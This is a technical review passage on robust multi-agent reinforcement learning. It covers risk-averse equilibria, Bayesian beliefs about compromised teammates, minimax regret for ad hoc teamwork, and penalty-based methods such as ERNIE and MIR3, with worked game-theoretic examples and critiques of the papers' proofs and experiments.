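The guarantee is too weak to explain the experiments. The stag-hunt test has 200 features and 75 steps, so the bound on average regret falls below $B$, the largest possible value, only after about $(200\times75)^3$, or 3.4 trillion, episodes, whereas training lasted 5,000. Regret is also measured in each player's own risk-adjusted value, so low regret shows that the policies are close to equilibrium, not that they earn high rewards or withstand an attack.

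In their other main result, Gonzales and colleagues prove that their equilibrium changes at most in proportion to errors in the estimated payoffs. A standard rule for selecting a Nash equilibrium lacks this stability. Suppose two players earn 1 if both choose the first action, $x$ if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. The rule selects the first action if $x$ is just below 1 and the second if it is just above, so a tiny error can reverse the policy. But Gonzales and colleagues' proof assumes that their equilibrium is unique, which is not always true. With $x=1$, risk-neutral players and $\epsilon=5$, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose the first action 50%, about 99% or about 1% of the time. Uniqueness requires enough randomness or risk aversion, and both reduce return when everyone behaves as expected.

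The first experiment is a stag hunt on a 9-by-9 grid, in which two agents each collect a resource and then meet. If both carry stag, they earn 4 each. If both carry hare, they earn 2 each. If they differ, the one with stag earns nothing and the other earns 2. The bold agents settled on stag, with a team return near 60 per episode, and the most cautious settled on hare, with a return near 20. (A larger $\tau$ means more caution in the paper's theory but less in its experiments.) Caution can reinforce itself in this game, because the more often one agent hunts hare, the more reason its partner has to do the same.

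Gonzales and colleagues then made the partner repeat one fixed action with some probability. The cautious agents kept most of their return, while the bold ones lost much of theirs. The paper calls this robustness, but it measures each agent's loss against that agent's own original return. A bold team with a return of 60 has to lose two thirds of it before a cautious team with a return of 20 overtakes it. If a disturbance causes a smaller loss than that, the cautious policy is overly conservative.

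The second experiment, in Overcooked, is more favourable. With their training partners, risk-averse agents earned about as much as risk-neutral ones, and agents that computed Nash equilibria earned less. When the partner repeated a fixed action 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return, while the Nash agents, the risk-neutral agents and the least risk-averse agents kept less than 40%. The risk-neutral agents chose their actions just as randomly, so the improvement seems to come from risk aversion rather than randomness.

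Gonzales and colleagues also paired cautious agents with Nash agents they had not trained with, and at moderate levels of caution the cautious agent earned two to three times as much reward as its partner. Both cooks receive the same reward for a delivered soup, so the difference must come from the smaller rewards for steps such as picking up a plate, which the cautious agent did more often. The ratio does not show how many soups the pair delivered, so it is weaker evidence of good teamwork than it looks. All these results come from a single training run per setting, with two agents and hand-designed features.

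## Beliefs about who is adversarial, and regret instead of return

A hunter that uses a risk measure becomes warier of every partner, even if only one is unreliable. It would give up less return if it could work out which partner to guard against. Another option is to judge a policy by its regret, the gap between its return and the best return available with the same partners.

### Threat scenarios

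A threat scenario labels each agent as normal or adversarial, so a team of $N$ agents has $2^N$ possible scenarios, which is 16 for four agents, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. M3DDPG and ROMAX avoid choosing among these scenarios by having each agent treat all the others as adversaries.

Nisioti, Bloembergen and Kaisers (2021), in *Robust Multi-agent Q-learning in Cooperative Games with Adversaries*, go through the scenarios explicitly but assume that exactly $K$ agents are compromised. Their algorithm, ROM-Q, extends minimax-Q and computes the value of a state as

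$$V(s)=\min_{|C|=K}\;\max_{\pi_{-C}}\;\min_{a_C}\;\sum_{a_{-C}}\pi_{-C}(a_{-C})\,Q(s,a_C,a_{-C}),$$

where $C$ is a group of $K$ compromised agents and $-C$ is everyone else. For each possible group, ROM-Q solves a linear program like the one in minimax-Q, then keeps the lowest value. The attacks exist only in this calculation, so nobody has to simulate them during training.

The value is slightly optimistic because the maximum comes after the choice of group. This treats the healthy agents as if they knew who was compromised, which they don't know in actual use.

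Nisioti and colleagues tested ROM-Q on two connected nodes that share incoming tasks and can hold three each. Processing a task or passing it on carries a penalty of between 1 and 4, and an overflow carries a penalty of 100. During evaluation, an adversary took over one node at each step with some probability. The Q-learning policy kept both nodes nearly full to reduce processing penalties, and its return fell sharply once that probability exceeded 10%. Minimax-Q and ROM-Q processed tasks earlier, which slightly lowered their return when there were no attacks. ROM-Q had the highest return against every attack tested. However, a system with two nodes presents the simplest possible choice of which node to attack.

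With 20 agents, each learning step needs 1,140 linear programs if three agents are compromised and 15,504 if five are. The designer also has to know $K$. *Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents* relaxes this requirement by allowing any group of up to $k$ agents to be corrupted, and proves that a suitable equilibrium exists even when the agents' rewards differ.

The *Mutual Information Regularization* paper argues that methods that train a real adversary for each scenario have another problem: each scenario gets too little practice, so the adversaries stay weak and the team remains vulnerable to stronger ones. In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) try to focus practice on the states where a failure does the most damage. They add a learner, the Switcher, that chooses when an agent fails and which one.

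### Updating a belief during the game

A team that prepares for every scenario at once still needs one way of behaving that suits them all. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, let the agents adapt instead. (In a "Byzantine" failure, a component may do anything.) At the start of each episode, nature draws a type $\theta$, which specifies who is compromised. The type stays fixed for the episode, and an adversary chooses the compromised agent's actions. The other agents don't know $\theta$, but each updates a belief about it from its own history $H$ of observations and actions.

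The paper contrasts two objectives:

$$\text{ex ante:}\;\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb E_{p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta(s)\Big],\qquad \text{ex interim:}\;\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb E_{p(\theta\mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta(s)\Big].$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the adversary's policy and $V_\theta$ is the team's value when the type is $\theta$. The ex ante objective weights the types by their prior probabilities throughout the game, while the ex interim objective weights them by the current belief. In both, the adversary minimises $V_\theta$ for each type.

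Suppose a hunter's partner is compromised with probability 10%. A healthy partner always hunts stag, and a compromised one always deserts at the last moment. On the way to the hunt, a healthy partner steps towards the stag 90% of the time and a compromised one 40% of the time. As before, a successful stag hunt gives a reward of 4 and hunting hare gives 3.

| What the hunter has seen | Belief that the partner is compromised | Value of stag | Choice |
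|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 3.60 | stag |
| One step towards the stag | 4.7% | 3.81 | stag |
| One step away | 40% | 2.40 | hare |
| One step away, then one towards | 22.9% | 3.09 | stag |

The hunter gives up on its partner after one suspicious step, though one good step afterwards is just enough to make stag the better choice again. But a compromised partner could walk towards the stag like a healthy one and desert at the end. If the hunter expects this, its belief that the partner is compromised stays at 10%. Otherwise that belief falls, and the hunter trusts its partner more just before the partner deserts.

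Li, Guo and colleagues prove that both kinds of equilibrium exist in finite games if the agents can randomise. They also prove that, as time goes to infinity, the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante one against the worst adversary, because the belief converges to the true type. This result guarantees little in a short episode, or if the damage comes early. The ex ante objective also looks weaker partly because of how the paper defines it. A policy with a memory of the game could learn to make the same inferences without an explicit belief, so the practical advantage of a belief is that it may make those inferences easier to learn.

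EIR-MAPPO builds on MAPPO. Exact updating by Bayes' rule would require every agent to have access to the others' policies, so each agent instead uses a belief network to estimate who is adversarial from its own history. The training algorithm has access to the identities of the compromised agents, so it can train this network like an ordinary classifier. Each agent's policy takes the history and the belief as inputs. The adversary learns faster than the team, so it stays close to the worst case for the team's current policy. Under certain assumptions about the two learning speeds, the method converges to an equilibrium with probability 1, though the proof gives no rate of convergence.

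The researchers tested each trained team by freezing it, taking over one agent and training a new adversary to control that agent. They repeated this for every agent and five random seeds. EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest return achievable under attack in all three environments: a small matrix game, a foraging task, and a StarCraft battle of four marines against three. Without an attack, it did about as well as plain MAPPO.

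The two-state matrix game from Han and colleagues' work is weak evidence for the value of beliefs, because a healthy agent can guarantee the maximum of 50 by choosing at random. StarCraft is a better test. A compromised marine that walked away from the battle drew two M3DDPG teammates after it, which left one marine to face three enemies. EIR-MAPPO teams retreated when wounded and concentrated their fire. Without the belief network, teams using the same algorithm sometimes retreated at the right moment but spread their fire over several enemies. The full EIR-MAPPO teams did as well as teams that were told who was compromised, so a more accurate belief would have added little.

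Across a wider range of disturbances, including random teammates and false observations, EIR-MAPPO's average return was about 6% above the baselines' in the first two environments and 25% above in StarCraft. All these tests compromised one agent at a time, as in training, so a team with two compromised agents would have to rely on a belief network that was not trained on such a case.

Adversaries may also have different objectives. In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) give every possible attack objective its own type. This produces infinitely many types, which they reduce to a finite number by grouping attack policies according to how well a reference team performs against them. They report better results than existing methods under a wide variety of attacks.

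### A worst case within each type

A belief over a few exact behaviours leaves gaps, because a real driver who gives way may do so at any distance. Bernhard and Knoll divide the whole range of possible behaviour into types and assume the worst only within each one. The value of an action $a_i$ is

$$\sum_{\theta}\Pr(\theta\mid H)\,\min_{a_{-i}\in A_\theta}Q(H,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

where $A_\theta$ contains the actions that fit type $\theta$.

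Using more types makes the result less cautious. Suppose the agent's return rises linearly from 0 to 10 as the gap left by another driver widens, and every gap is equally likely. With one type, the value is the overall worst case, 0. With two equal types, it is the average of their worst cases, 0 and 5, which is 2.5. Five types give 4, ten give 4.5, and the value approaches the ordinary average of 5 as the types become narrower. In simulated junction and lane-change tasks, this planner did as well as one that knew the other drivers' true behaviour.

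### Hedging against a wrong model

A belief is dangerous if the model behind it is wrong. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) gave an early account of this problem in poker. A player can play the best response to its model of an opponent, but may lose heavily if the opponent changes. An equilibrium strategy is safe but wins little from a weak opponent.

To compute a restricted Nash response, the player assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability $p$ and is otherwise free to play whatever hurts the player most, then solves this modified game. At $p=0$ the solution is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at $p=1$ it is the best response to the model. For any $p$ in between, no equally safe strategy wins more against the modelled opponent.

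Suppose an agent is playing matching pennies, which it wins if the coins match, and its model predicts that the opponent will show heads 70% of the time. Always showing heads wins an average of 0.4 per round if the model is right, but loses 1 per round to an opponent who has noticed and always shows tails. Tossing a fair coin averages zero against either opponent. If $p$ is the probability that the model is right, the agent should always show heads only if $0.4p > 1-p$, which requires $p$ to be above about 71%. In poker, the tradeoff was often much better, because players could become far less exploitable by giving up a small part of their winnings.

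### A worst-case prior over partners

The methods so far need a belief about how likely each partner or opponent is. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) examine what an agent should do without such a belief in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Training usually pairs it with every member of a population equally often, which optimises its return only for that mixture.

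Villin and colleagues let an adversary choose the mixture. A team $\sigma$ consists of one or more copies of the agent and some partners from a fixed population. If $U(\pi,\sigma)$ is the average return of the agent's copies in that team, the agent solves

$$\max_\pi\;\min_\beta\;\sum_\sigma\beta(\sigma)\,U(\pi,\sigma),$$

where $\beta$ is a probability distribution over teams. The adversary can put all the probability on the agent's worst team, so the best guaranteed return is the same as if it had picked a team directly. Unlike in M3DDPG, however, the adversary can only choose among partners who exist in the population. It cannot make a partner behave in a way that no member of the population would.

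Because the adversary may mix, the problem has the same value whichever side commits first. In a finite game, a randomised policy is equivalent to drawing a deterministic policy at random. The expected return is then linear in the probabilities of both sides, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. The resulting policy earns at least this value under any mixture of teams, and no other policy earns more under the worst mixture. (The proof strictly covers only teams with a single copy of the agent. If several copies randomise independently, the return is no longer linear and the two values can differ.)

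During training, the algorithm estimates the policy's return with every team, shifts probability towards teams with low returns, and improves the policy on the new mixture. This is a form of gradient descent-ascent, which can cycle, so the theoretical version outputs a policy chosen at random from those produced during training instead of the final policy.

### Minimax regret

If one team is hopeless, the adversary can give it all the probability, and then the agent learns nothing. Villin and colleagues therefore consider a second objective based on regret:

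$$R(\pi,\sigma)=U^{*}(\sigma)-U(\pi,\sigma),\qquad U^{*}(\sigma)=\max_{\pi'}U(\pi',\sigma).$$

Minimax regret looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible.

In the earlier two-player stag hunt, the agent may face a partner who always hunts stag or one who always deserts. A max-min agent never hunts stag, because hare guarantees 3. If the agent instead hunts stag with probability $q$, it earns $4q+3(1-q)$ with the loyal partner when it could have earned 4, so its regret is $1-q$. With the deserter, it earns $3(1-q)$ when it could have earned 3, so its regret is $3q$.

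| Chance of hunting stag | Regret with loyal partner | Regret with deserter | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The maximum regret is lowest where the two regrets are equal, at $q=1/4$. This policy earns 3.25 with the loyal partner and 2.25 with the deserter, so it gives up part of the guaranteed 3 for a chance at the stag. The worst prior also changes, because an adversary that minimises return always sends the deserter, whereas one that maximises regret sends the loyal partner with probability 3/4.

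If a third partner scares off all the game, every policy scores zero with that partner. Max-min then ranks all policies equally, as in the earlier hopeless case. But every policy also has zero regret with this partner, because none could have done better. The partner therefore never determines the largest regret, and the minimax-regret answer remains $q=1/4$.

An unrealistically good partner can distort regret in the opposite direction. Suppose the population also includes a partner with whom a stag is worth 40. Hunting hare with that partner has a regret of 37, so the minimax-regret policy now hunts stag 92.5% of the time, and its average return with the deserter falls to 0.23. Minimax regret is still a worst-case criterion, and its result depends just as heavily on which partners are in the set.

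*Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) compares the two criteria in team games with hidden types. Starting from the same expected distribution over three types, an adversary that minimises payoff favours a different type from one that maximises regret. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) applies minimax regret to a single agent that is unsure which of several models describes its environment. His method approximates the solution, and he corrected an earlier claim that it was exact under certain assumptions.

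### Return and regret in experiments

Villin and colleagues first used a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two cooperators earn 4 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns nothing. The partners followed nine fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, and the researchers could calculate all returns exactly.

| Training | Average return | Worst return | Largest regret |
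|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min return | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |
| All teams equally likely | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| Self-play | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 |

Each of the first three methods did best on its own objective. The max-min policy mostly defects, which guarantees 1 per round. Its largest regret of 9 probably comes from meeting a copy of itself, where each copy earns 3 by defecting but could have earned 12 by cooperating. Minimax regret more than halves the largest regret and lowers the worst return by only 0.74.

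Part of the max-min policy's poor average was avoidable. Its training soon concentrated on a partner who always defects, so it never learned to respond to cooperation. A policy with the same worst return could have done better with friendlier partners, which is the kind of improvement Abate and colleagues look for with their best-effort criterion.

The policies were then paired with 512 new partners whose behaviour was close to that of the training partners. The max-min policy's worst return was still 3.00, and the minimax-regret policy's largest regret, 4.35, was still the lowest of any policy. Villin and colleagues prove that if every new team is within a distance $\epsilon$ of some training team, the max-min policy's worst return can fall by at most $\epsilon T^2r_{\max}/2$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward. With $\epsilon=0.5$, this allows a fall of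 11.25, which is more than the policy's entire worst return, so the policies did much better than the theory guarantees.

The second experiment used a cooking game similar to Overcooked, with two kitchens and ten training partners that differed in how much weight they gave to others' rewards and to avoiding losses. Each soup gave both cooks a reward of 20. The test partners came from a separate training run.

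| Training | Worst return, training partners | Average return, new partners | Worst return, new partners | Largest regret, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min return | 225 | 196 | 66 | 266 |
| Minimax regret | 144 | 172 | 65 | 248 |
| All teams equally likely | 97 | 151 | 34 | 327 |
| Self-play | 16 | 117 | 7 | 368 |

Max-min training had the highest average return here, so there is no sign of excessive caution. With the training partners, it averaged 267, compared with 210 for the policy trained on all teams equally. Equal weighting is supposed to maximise that average, so it must have stopped well short of its optimum. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing mixture acted as a curriculum, which led the agent to explore more. As with RARL, the gain may come from easier learning instead of the worst-case criterion.

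The algorithm also drew a team at random 5% of the time, so the agent kept encountering easier partners. Even so, its worst return fell from 225 to 66 with new partners. A guarantee over ten partners gives little assurance about an eleventh who behaves differently. The largest regrets under max-min and minimax regret differ by an amount within the uncertainty of three training runs.

### What the agent has to know in advance

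Beliefs and worst-case priors both need a list of possible partners or types. A type missing from the list has a prior probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule it stays at zero whatever the agent observes. Adding partners makes the list more complete, but it also brings back the original problem of preparing for behaviour that nobody will show.

Calculating regret also requires knowing the best achievable return with every team. In the cooking game, Villin and colleagues estimated each of these returns by training a separate policy for 10 million steps. With two cooks and ten possible partners, there are 11 possible teams, counting the agent paired with a copy of itself, so the estimates took 110 million steps per kitchen, nearly three times the 40 million for the policy itself. With five cooks, there would be 1,001 teams and the estimates would take about 10 billion steps.

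These estimates can also be wrong in a way that is hard to notice. If the separate policy fails to learn how to work with a difficult partner, its return will be low and so will the estimated regret. The partner then looks impossible to work with, and minimax regret ignores it just when the agent most needs practice with it. Villin and colleagues suspect that such errors are one reason regret did worse than return in the kitchen.

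## Regularisation in place of an adversary

Regularisation subtracts a penalty from the agent's objective when the policy or value estimate is too sensitive to its inputs. It needs no list of possible partners and, in some versions, no adversary. For some penalties, the penalised objective exactly equals the worst-case return.

### A worst case written as a penalty

Suppose a policy's return is $w\cdot x$, where $x$ lists the conditions it meets and $w$ gives the effect of each condition on the return. An adversary may add an error $e$ of length at most $r$ to the conditions. The worst case is then

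$$\min_{\lVert e\rVert\le r}\,w\cdot(x+e)=w\cdot x-r\lVert w\rVert .$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $w\cdot e$ is at least $-\lVert w\rVert\lVert e\rVert$, and the error $e=-r\,w/\lVert w\rVert$ reaches that limit. The agent can therefore calculate the worst case without searching for it.

If there is no error and $x=(3,1)$, policy A with $w=(3,4)$ returns 13 and policy B with $w=(4,0)$ returns 12. Their weight vectors have lengths 5 and 4, so at a radius of 2 their worst-case returns are 3 and 4. The agent switches from A to B once the radius exceeds 1.

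The shape of the uncertainty set determines the penalty. If the adversary can change each condition separately by up to $r$, the penalty is $r$ times the sum of the absolute weights. When $r = 2$, A's worst case is now −1, while B's is still 4.

An exact penalty selects the same policy as the max-min objective, so the policy is just as conservative. The penalty only removes the need to search for the worst case. It makes the policy less conservative only if it corresponds to a smaller or more realistic uncertainty set.

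If the return is not linear, subtracting $r$ times the length of its gradient only approximates the worst case. For the earlier critic $Q(b)=4b^4-4b^2+b+1$ at $b=0.3$, the estimate for a radius of 0.1 is 0.88, close to the true minimum of 0.86. For a radius of 1.06, which just includes the deep valley, the estimate is −0.05, while the true minimum is −0.74. A gradient penalty therefore makes the same error as M3DDPG's single step, because both treat the critic as linear.

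### The equivalence in Markov games

McMahan and colleagues prove the corresponding result for robust Markov games. In a one-round game with uncertain rewards, player $i$'s worst-case return is

$$\min_{R\in\mathcal R_i}\pi_i^{\top}(r_i^{\star}+R)\,\pi_{-i}=\pi_i^{\top}r_i^{\star}\pi_{-i}-\sigma_{\mathcal R_i}\big(-\pi_i\pi_{-i}^{\top}\big),\qquad \sigma_{\mathcal R_i}(y)=\max_{R\in\mathcal R_i}\langle R,y\rangle .$$

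Here $r_i^{\star}$ is the table of expected rewards and $\mathcal R_i$ is the set of possible errors in it. The support function $\sigma$ of $\mathcal R_i$ generalises $r\lVert w\rVert$ from the linear example. A set of policies is a robust Nash equilibrium exactly when it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player's objective includes this penalty. The result extends to games with many steps by working backwards from the last step.

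The uncertainty set must be s-rectangular, closed and convex. If it depends on the policies, it must change continuously with them. The worst-case reward must be bounded below, and the penalty must be convex in the player's own policy. A fixed, bounded set of reward errors meets all the conditions on rewards.

Suppose a hunter's partner always hunts stag, so stag is worth 4 and hare 3, but the hunter is unsure of both rewards. Nature chooses a pair of errors with a combined length of at most 2, without seeing which action the hunter draws. If the hunter hunts stag with probability $q$, its worst-case return is

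$$3+q-2\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}.$$

Always hunting stag guarantees a return of 2. Hunting stag about 69% of the time is the best choice and guarantees 2.18, because nature has to divide its errors between the two actions. This lowers the hunter's nominal return by 0.31. If nature could instead lower each reward separately by up to 2, the penalty would be 2 for every policy, and the hunter would always hunt stag.

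When transitions are uncertain, the penalty also depends on the values of future states. For one family of uncertainty sets, it is $\beta\lVert V\rVert\lVert\pi\rVert$, where $\beta$ is the radius of the set and $V$ is the vector of those values. These sets include transition tables whose entries do not add up to one, so adding the same constant to every future value can change the penalty even though the risk stays the same. A total-variation ball avoids this problem because its penalty depends only on differences between values.

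The equivalence also covers entropy bonuses, which many algorithms use to keep policies random, but for them the uncertainty set depends on the player's own policy. In the published example, the lowest possible error for action $a$ is $\tau\log\pi(a)$, where $\tau$ is the size of the bonus. This formula seems to have the wrong sign, because it would penalise randomness. With the opposite sign, nature could only raise rewards unless the set were also shifted downwards. An equivalent uncertainty set is therefore useful evidence of robustness only if it contains errors that could really occur.

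### ERNIE: a penalty on abrupt changes

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* introduced ERNIE, which penalises a policy for reacting strongly to small changes in what an agent observes. For agent $k$ the penalty is

$$R_\pi(o_k;\theta_k)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}D\big(\pi_{\theta_k}(o_k+\delta),\,\pi_{\theta_k}(o_k)\big),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for a random policy and an ordinary distance for a deterministic one. Training minimises the usual loss plus $\lambda$ times the sum of these penalties. For a deterministic linear policy $\mu(o)=w\cdot o$, the penalty is $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$, the same as in the linear example.

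ERNIE still has an inner maximisation, but it maximises the change in behaviour rather than the harm. It takes several gradient steps, each moving $\delta$ in the direction that increases $D$. The search cannot start from $\delta=0$, where $D$ is at its minimum.

Bukharin and colleagues found that this training could be unstable. They therefore treat it as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader anticipates a follower's reply. The perturbation $\delta^K$ found after $K$ steps depends on the policy's parameters, so the policy's gradient has two parts:

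$$\frac{dR_\pi}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial R_\pi}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial R_\pi}{\partial\delta^K}\,\frac{\partial\delta^K}{\partial\theta}.$$

The gradient of the penalty $D$ with respect to the policy's parameters has two parts. The first is the parameters' effect on $D$ with the perturbation $\delta$ held fixed, and the second is their effect through the $\delta$ that the search finds. Ordinary adversarial training uses only the first. For example, let the policy be $\mu(o)=wo$ with $w=1$, and let $D$ be the squared difference between its actions with and without the perturbation. If the search starts at $\delta=0.1$ and takes one gradient ascent step with step size 0.5, it reaches $\delta=0.2$. Both parts of the gradient are then 0.08, because increasing $w$ magnifies the effect of a given perturbation and also makes the search move further.

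The second part would normally be zero if the search always found the worst perturbation, for the same reason that a shift in the worst reply has no first-order effect in M3DDPG. The Stackelberg correction matters because the search is incomplete.

A second version, ERNIE-A, deals with teammates who behave unexpectedly. It penalises the team's Q-function for changing when up to $K$ agents change their actions:

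$$R_Q(s,a)=\max_{a'\text{ differs from }a\text{ in at most }K\text{ actions}}\big(Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')\big)^2 .$$

The algorithm tries every alternative action for every agent, keeps the change with the largest effect, and repeats until it has changed $K$ actions. Changing one agent's action was enough in the tests.

This penalty can conceal a real danger. In the stag hunt, the value of hunting stag falls from 4 to 0 when the partner deserts. A critic that has to give both cases similar values would be wrong about at least one, and its agent could become too trusting or too cautious.

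### What ERNIE's theory guarantees

One of Bukharin and colleagues' theorems concerns false observations. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a policy's action probabilities change by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the observed state. If every observation is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, the return changes by no more than

$$\frac{2L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This holds even if the environment itself changes abruptly from one state to the next. Another theorem is that if rewards and transition probabilities change gradually with the state, some smooth policy has a return close to the best possible.

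The two theorems together don't guarantee a policy that is both robust and close to optimal, because the robustness guarantee requires a much smaller $L$ than the near-optimality guarantee. With $\gamma=0.95$, the highest possible return is 20. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1 when observations are off by 0.1, $L$ must be at most 0.0125. Suppose there are five actions, and rewards and transition probabilities change by at most 1 per unit of distance. The paper's formula then guarantees that some policy with an $L$ of about 6,400 comes within 1 of the best return. Such a policy could switch completely from one action to another over a distance of 0.0003.

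These are worst-case bounds, and a particular task may well have a good policy that is much smoother. But the gap widens with more agents, because the theory treats a team as one large agent and the number of actions in the formula becomes the number of joint actions.

### ERNIE's tests

The main experiments used four traffic lights on a two-by-two grid. After training under normal conditions, the researchers changed the cars' speed, the traffic flow or the road network, or added noise to the observations. They added ERNIE to two existing multi-agent algorithms, QCOMBO and COMA. These are the rewards with COMA, where values closer to zero are better:

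| Test conditions | COMA alone | ERNIE, ordinary training | ERNIE, Stackelberg training |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | −94.0 | −83.1 | −78.4 |
| Weak observation noise | −108.1 | −84.7 | −86.4 |
| Strong observation noise | −113.2 | −101.4 | −102.5 |
| Changed car speed | −108.5 | −91.7 | −91.7 |

Both versions of ERNIE did better than COMA in every row, including the first, which had no disturbance, so there is no sign of excessive caution. But this also means that much of ERNIE's advantage under disturbance was already there without it. Under strong noise, COMA lost 19 points and Stackelberg ERNIE lost 24, so the penalty did not reduce the damage. It did reduce the damage from weak noise, from 14 points to 8.

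Stackelberg training was better than ordinary training only under the original conditions. The paper also claims an advantage under weak noise, but ordinary training had the better average there, by a margin smaller than the spread of the scores.

Results were mixed when the four trained lights were copied to fill a larger, six-by-six grid. With QCOMBO, Stackelberg ERNIE improved the reward from −321 to −153. With COMA, it scored −337, slightly worse than the −331 achieved with no penalty, while ordinary ERNIE scored −319.

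A control experiment replaced the worst perturbation in the penalty with random noise. The resulting policies did well when the test also used random noise but poorly when the cars' speed changed, so searching for the worst perturbation contributed something. In a separate test with ten starting networks per method, the best runs were equally good with and without ERNIE, but the worst runs were much better with it. The penalty may therefore help partly by making training more reliable.

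ERNIE-A also kept a higher reward than its baselines when an attacker changed one random agent's action 3% or 5% of the time. In four particle-world tasks with observation noise, ERNIE did at least as well as MADDPG. None of these tests involved training a new adversary to exploit the finished policies, so they provide little evidence of worst-case performance.

### MIR3: a penalty on dependence

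*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* does without an adversary in training altogether. Its method, MIR3, trains a cooperative team under normal conditions but replaces the reward $r_t$ with

$$r_t-\lambda\,I(h_t;a_t).$$

The mutual information $I(h_t;a_t)$ measures how much an agent's history of observations and actions reveals about its next action. It is zero if the agent acts the same way whatever has happened. A compromised teammate can influence the others only through what they observe, so agents that depend less on their histories are harder to mislead.

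The exact quantity is too hard to compute, so a separate network estimates an upper bound on it. The penalty works with any cooperative algorithm because it changes only the reward.

Suppose a marine can fire at either of two enemies and earns 1 for choosing the one its team is attacking. A teammate's movement shows which one that is, and both are equally likely. If the marine follows this signal with probability $c$, the mutual information is

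$$\log2+c\log c+(1-c)\log(1-c),$$

and the best choice is $c=1/(1+e^{-1/\lambda})$. A compromised teammate always signals the wrong enemy.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Follows the signal | Reward with a healthy teammate | Reward with a compromised teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 55% | 0.55 | 0.45 |

As $\lambda$ grows, the marine approaches the max-min policy, which ignores the signal and earns 0.5 either way. The penalty therefore does not remove the trade-off between nominal and worst-case performance. It also applies equally to all information, so a marine is penalised for reacting to its own injuries as well as to its teammates. The policy keeps such reactions only if they earn enough reward to offset the penalty.

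In many tasks, an agent can do well without relying closely on its teammates. The penalty may then reduce performance only slightly, and may even improve it by removing habits the agent learned by accident.

### The claimed lower bound

The paper presents MIR3 as provably robust. Its objective is the team's return without an attack plus the average, over all threat scenarios, of its return against the worst adversary. Both parts include an entropy bonus. The central claim is that this objective is at least

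$$\sum_t\mathbb E\big[r_t-\lambda I(h_t;a_t)\big],$$

where the expectation covers only episodes without an attack. Raising this quantity would then raise a lower bound on the full objective.

The proof models both the team and the adversary as choosing actions at random, with probabilities that depend exponentially on the actions' values, so the adversary's policy can be rewritten in terms of the team's. It then assumes that every history is equally likely when averaged over all attack scenarios. The paper acknowledges that this assumption may not hold in every environment and that the bound may be loose.

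The proof also drops the reward earned under attack from one line to the next, and the paper does not comment on this. The step is valid only if that reward cannot be negative. Even then, a team that earns nothing under attack can have the same bound as one that earns a great deal, so the bound does not guarantee any return under attack.

McMahan and colleagues' equivalence for Markov games covers penalties for moving away from a fixed reference policy. It does not cover MIR3, which penalises the distance from the agent's own average behaviour, because that average changes during training. The case for MIR3 therefore depends on its experiments.

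### StarCraft and ten robots

The researchers tested MIR3 on six StarCraft tasks, using both MADDPG and QMIX, which combines the agents' separate value estimates into one for the team. They compared it with M3DDPG, ROMAX, ERNIE and ROM-Q, though M3DDPG and ROMAX could run only with MADDPG.

Each team was trained with five random seeds, and its policies were then frozen. A new adversary was trained to control one agent, and this was repeated for every agent. The teams received extra units because losing a single unit made the original battles unwinnable.

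MIR3 resisted these attacks better than every other method on all six tasks and with both algorithms. It also did best when the adversary controlled two units. Without an attack, it performed as well as the unprotected algorithms, and sometimes slightly better.

In recordings of a battle between four marines and three enemies, a compromised marine could draw plain MADDPG agents forward without firing, and the enemies killed them. Agents trained with the robust methods built on MADDPG were rarely misled in this way, but they stopped focusing their fire on one enemy and eventually lost the battle. MIR3 agents continued to focus their fire. With QMIX, the compromised marine often misled the agents of every rival method. In a larger battle of nine against eight, even MIR3 agents sometimes failed to attack the same enemy.

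In a second task, ten robots had to gather in one place. MADDPG robots had learned in simulation to form a tight group and wait for the rest, so they kept waiting for an adversary that never joined them. MIR3 robots chased the adversary, although they had not encountered one in training.

The researchers then transferred the simulated policies, including the adversary's, to ten small robots in a two-metre-square arena. MIR3's average reward was 14.29% higher than that of the best competing method. Its robots gathered without being misled, but the chase did not reappear. The adversary had learned only in simulation, and one trained on the real robots might have done more damage.

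### Why the rival methods failed

The rival methods handled the disturbances they were trained on but not newly trained attackers. The paper attributes this to M3DDPG and ROMAX treating every other agent as an adversary, and to ROM-Q training too little on each threat scenario. Large perturbations make M3DDPG and ROMAX policies too cautious, while small ones protect them too little.

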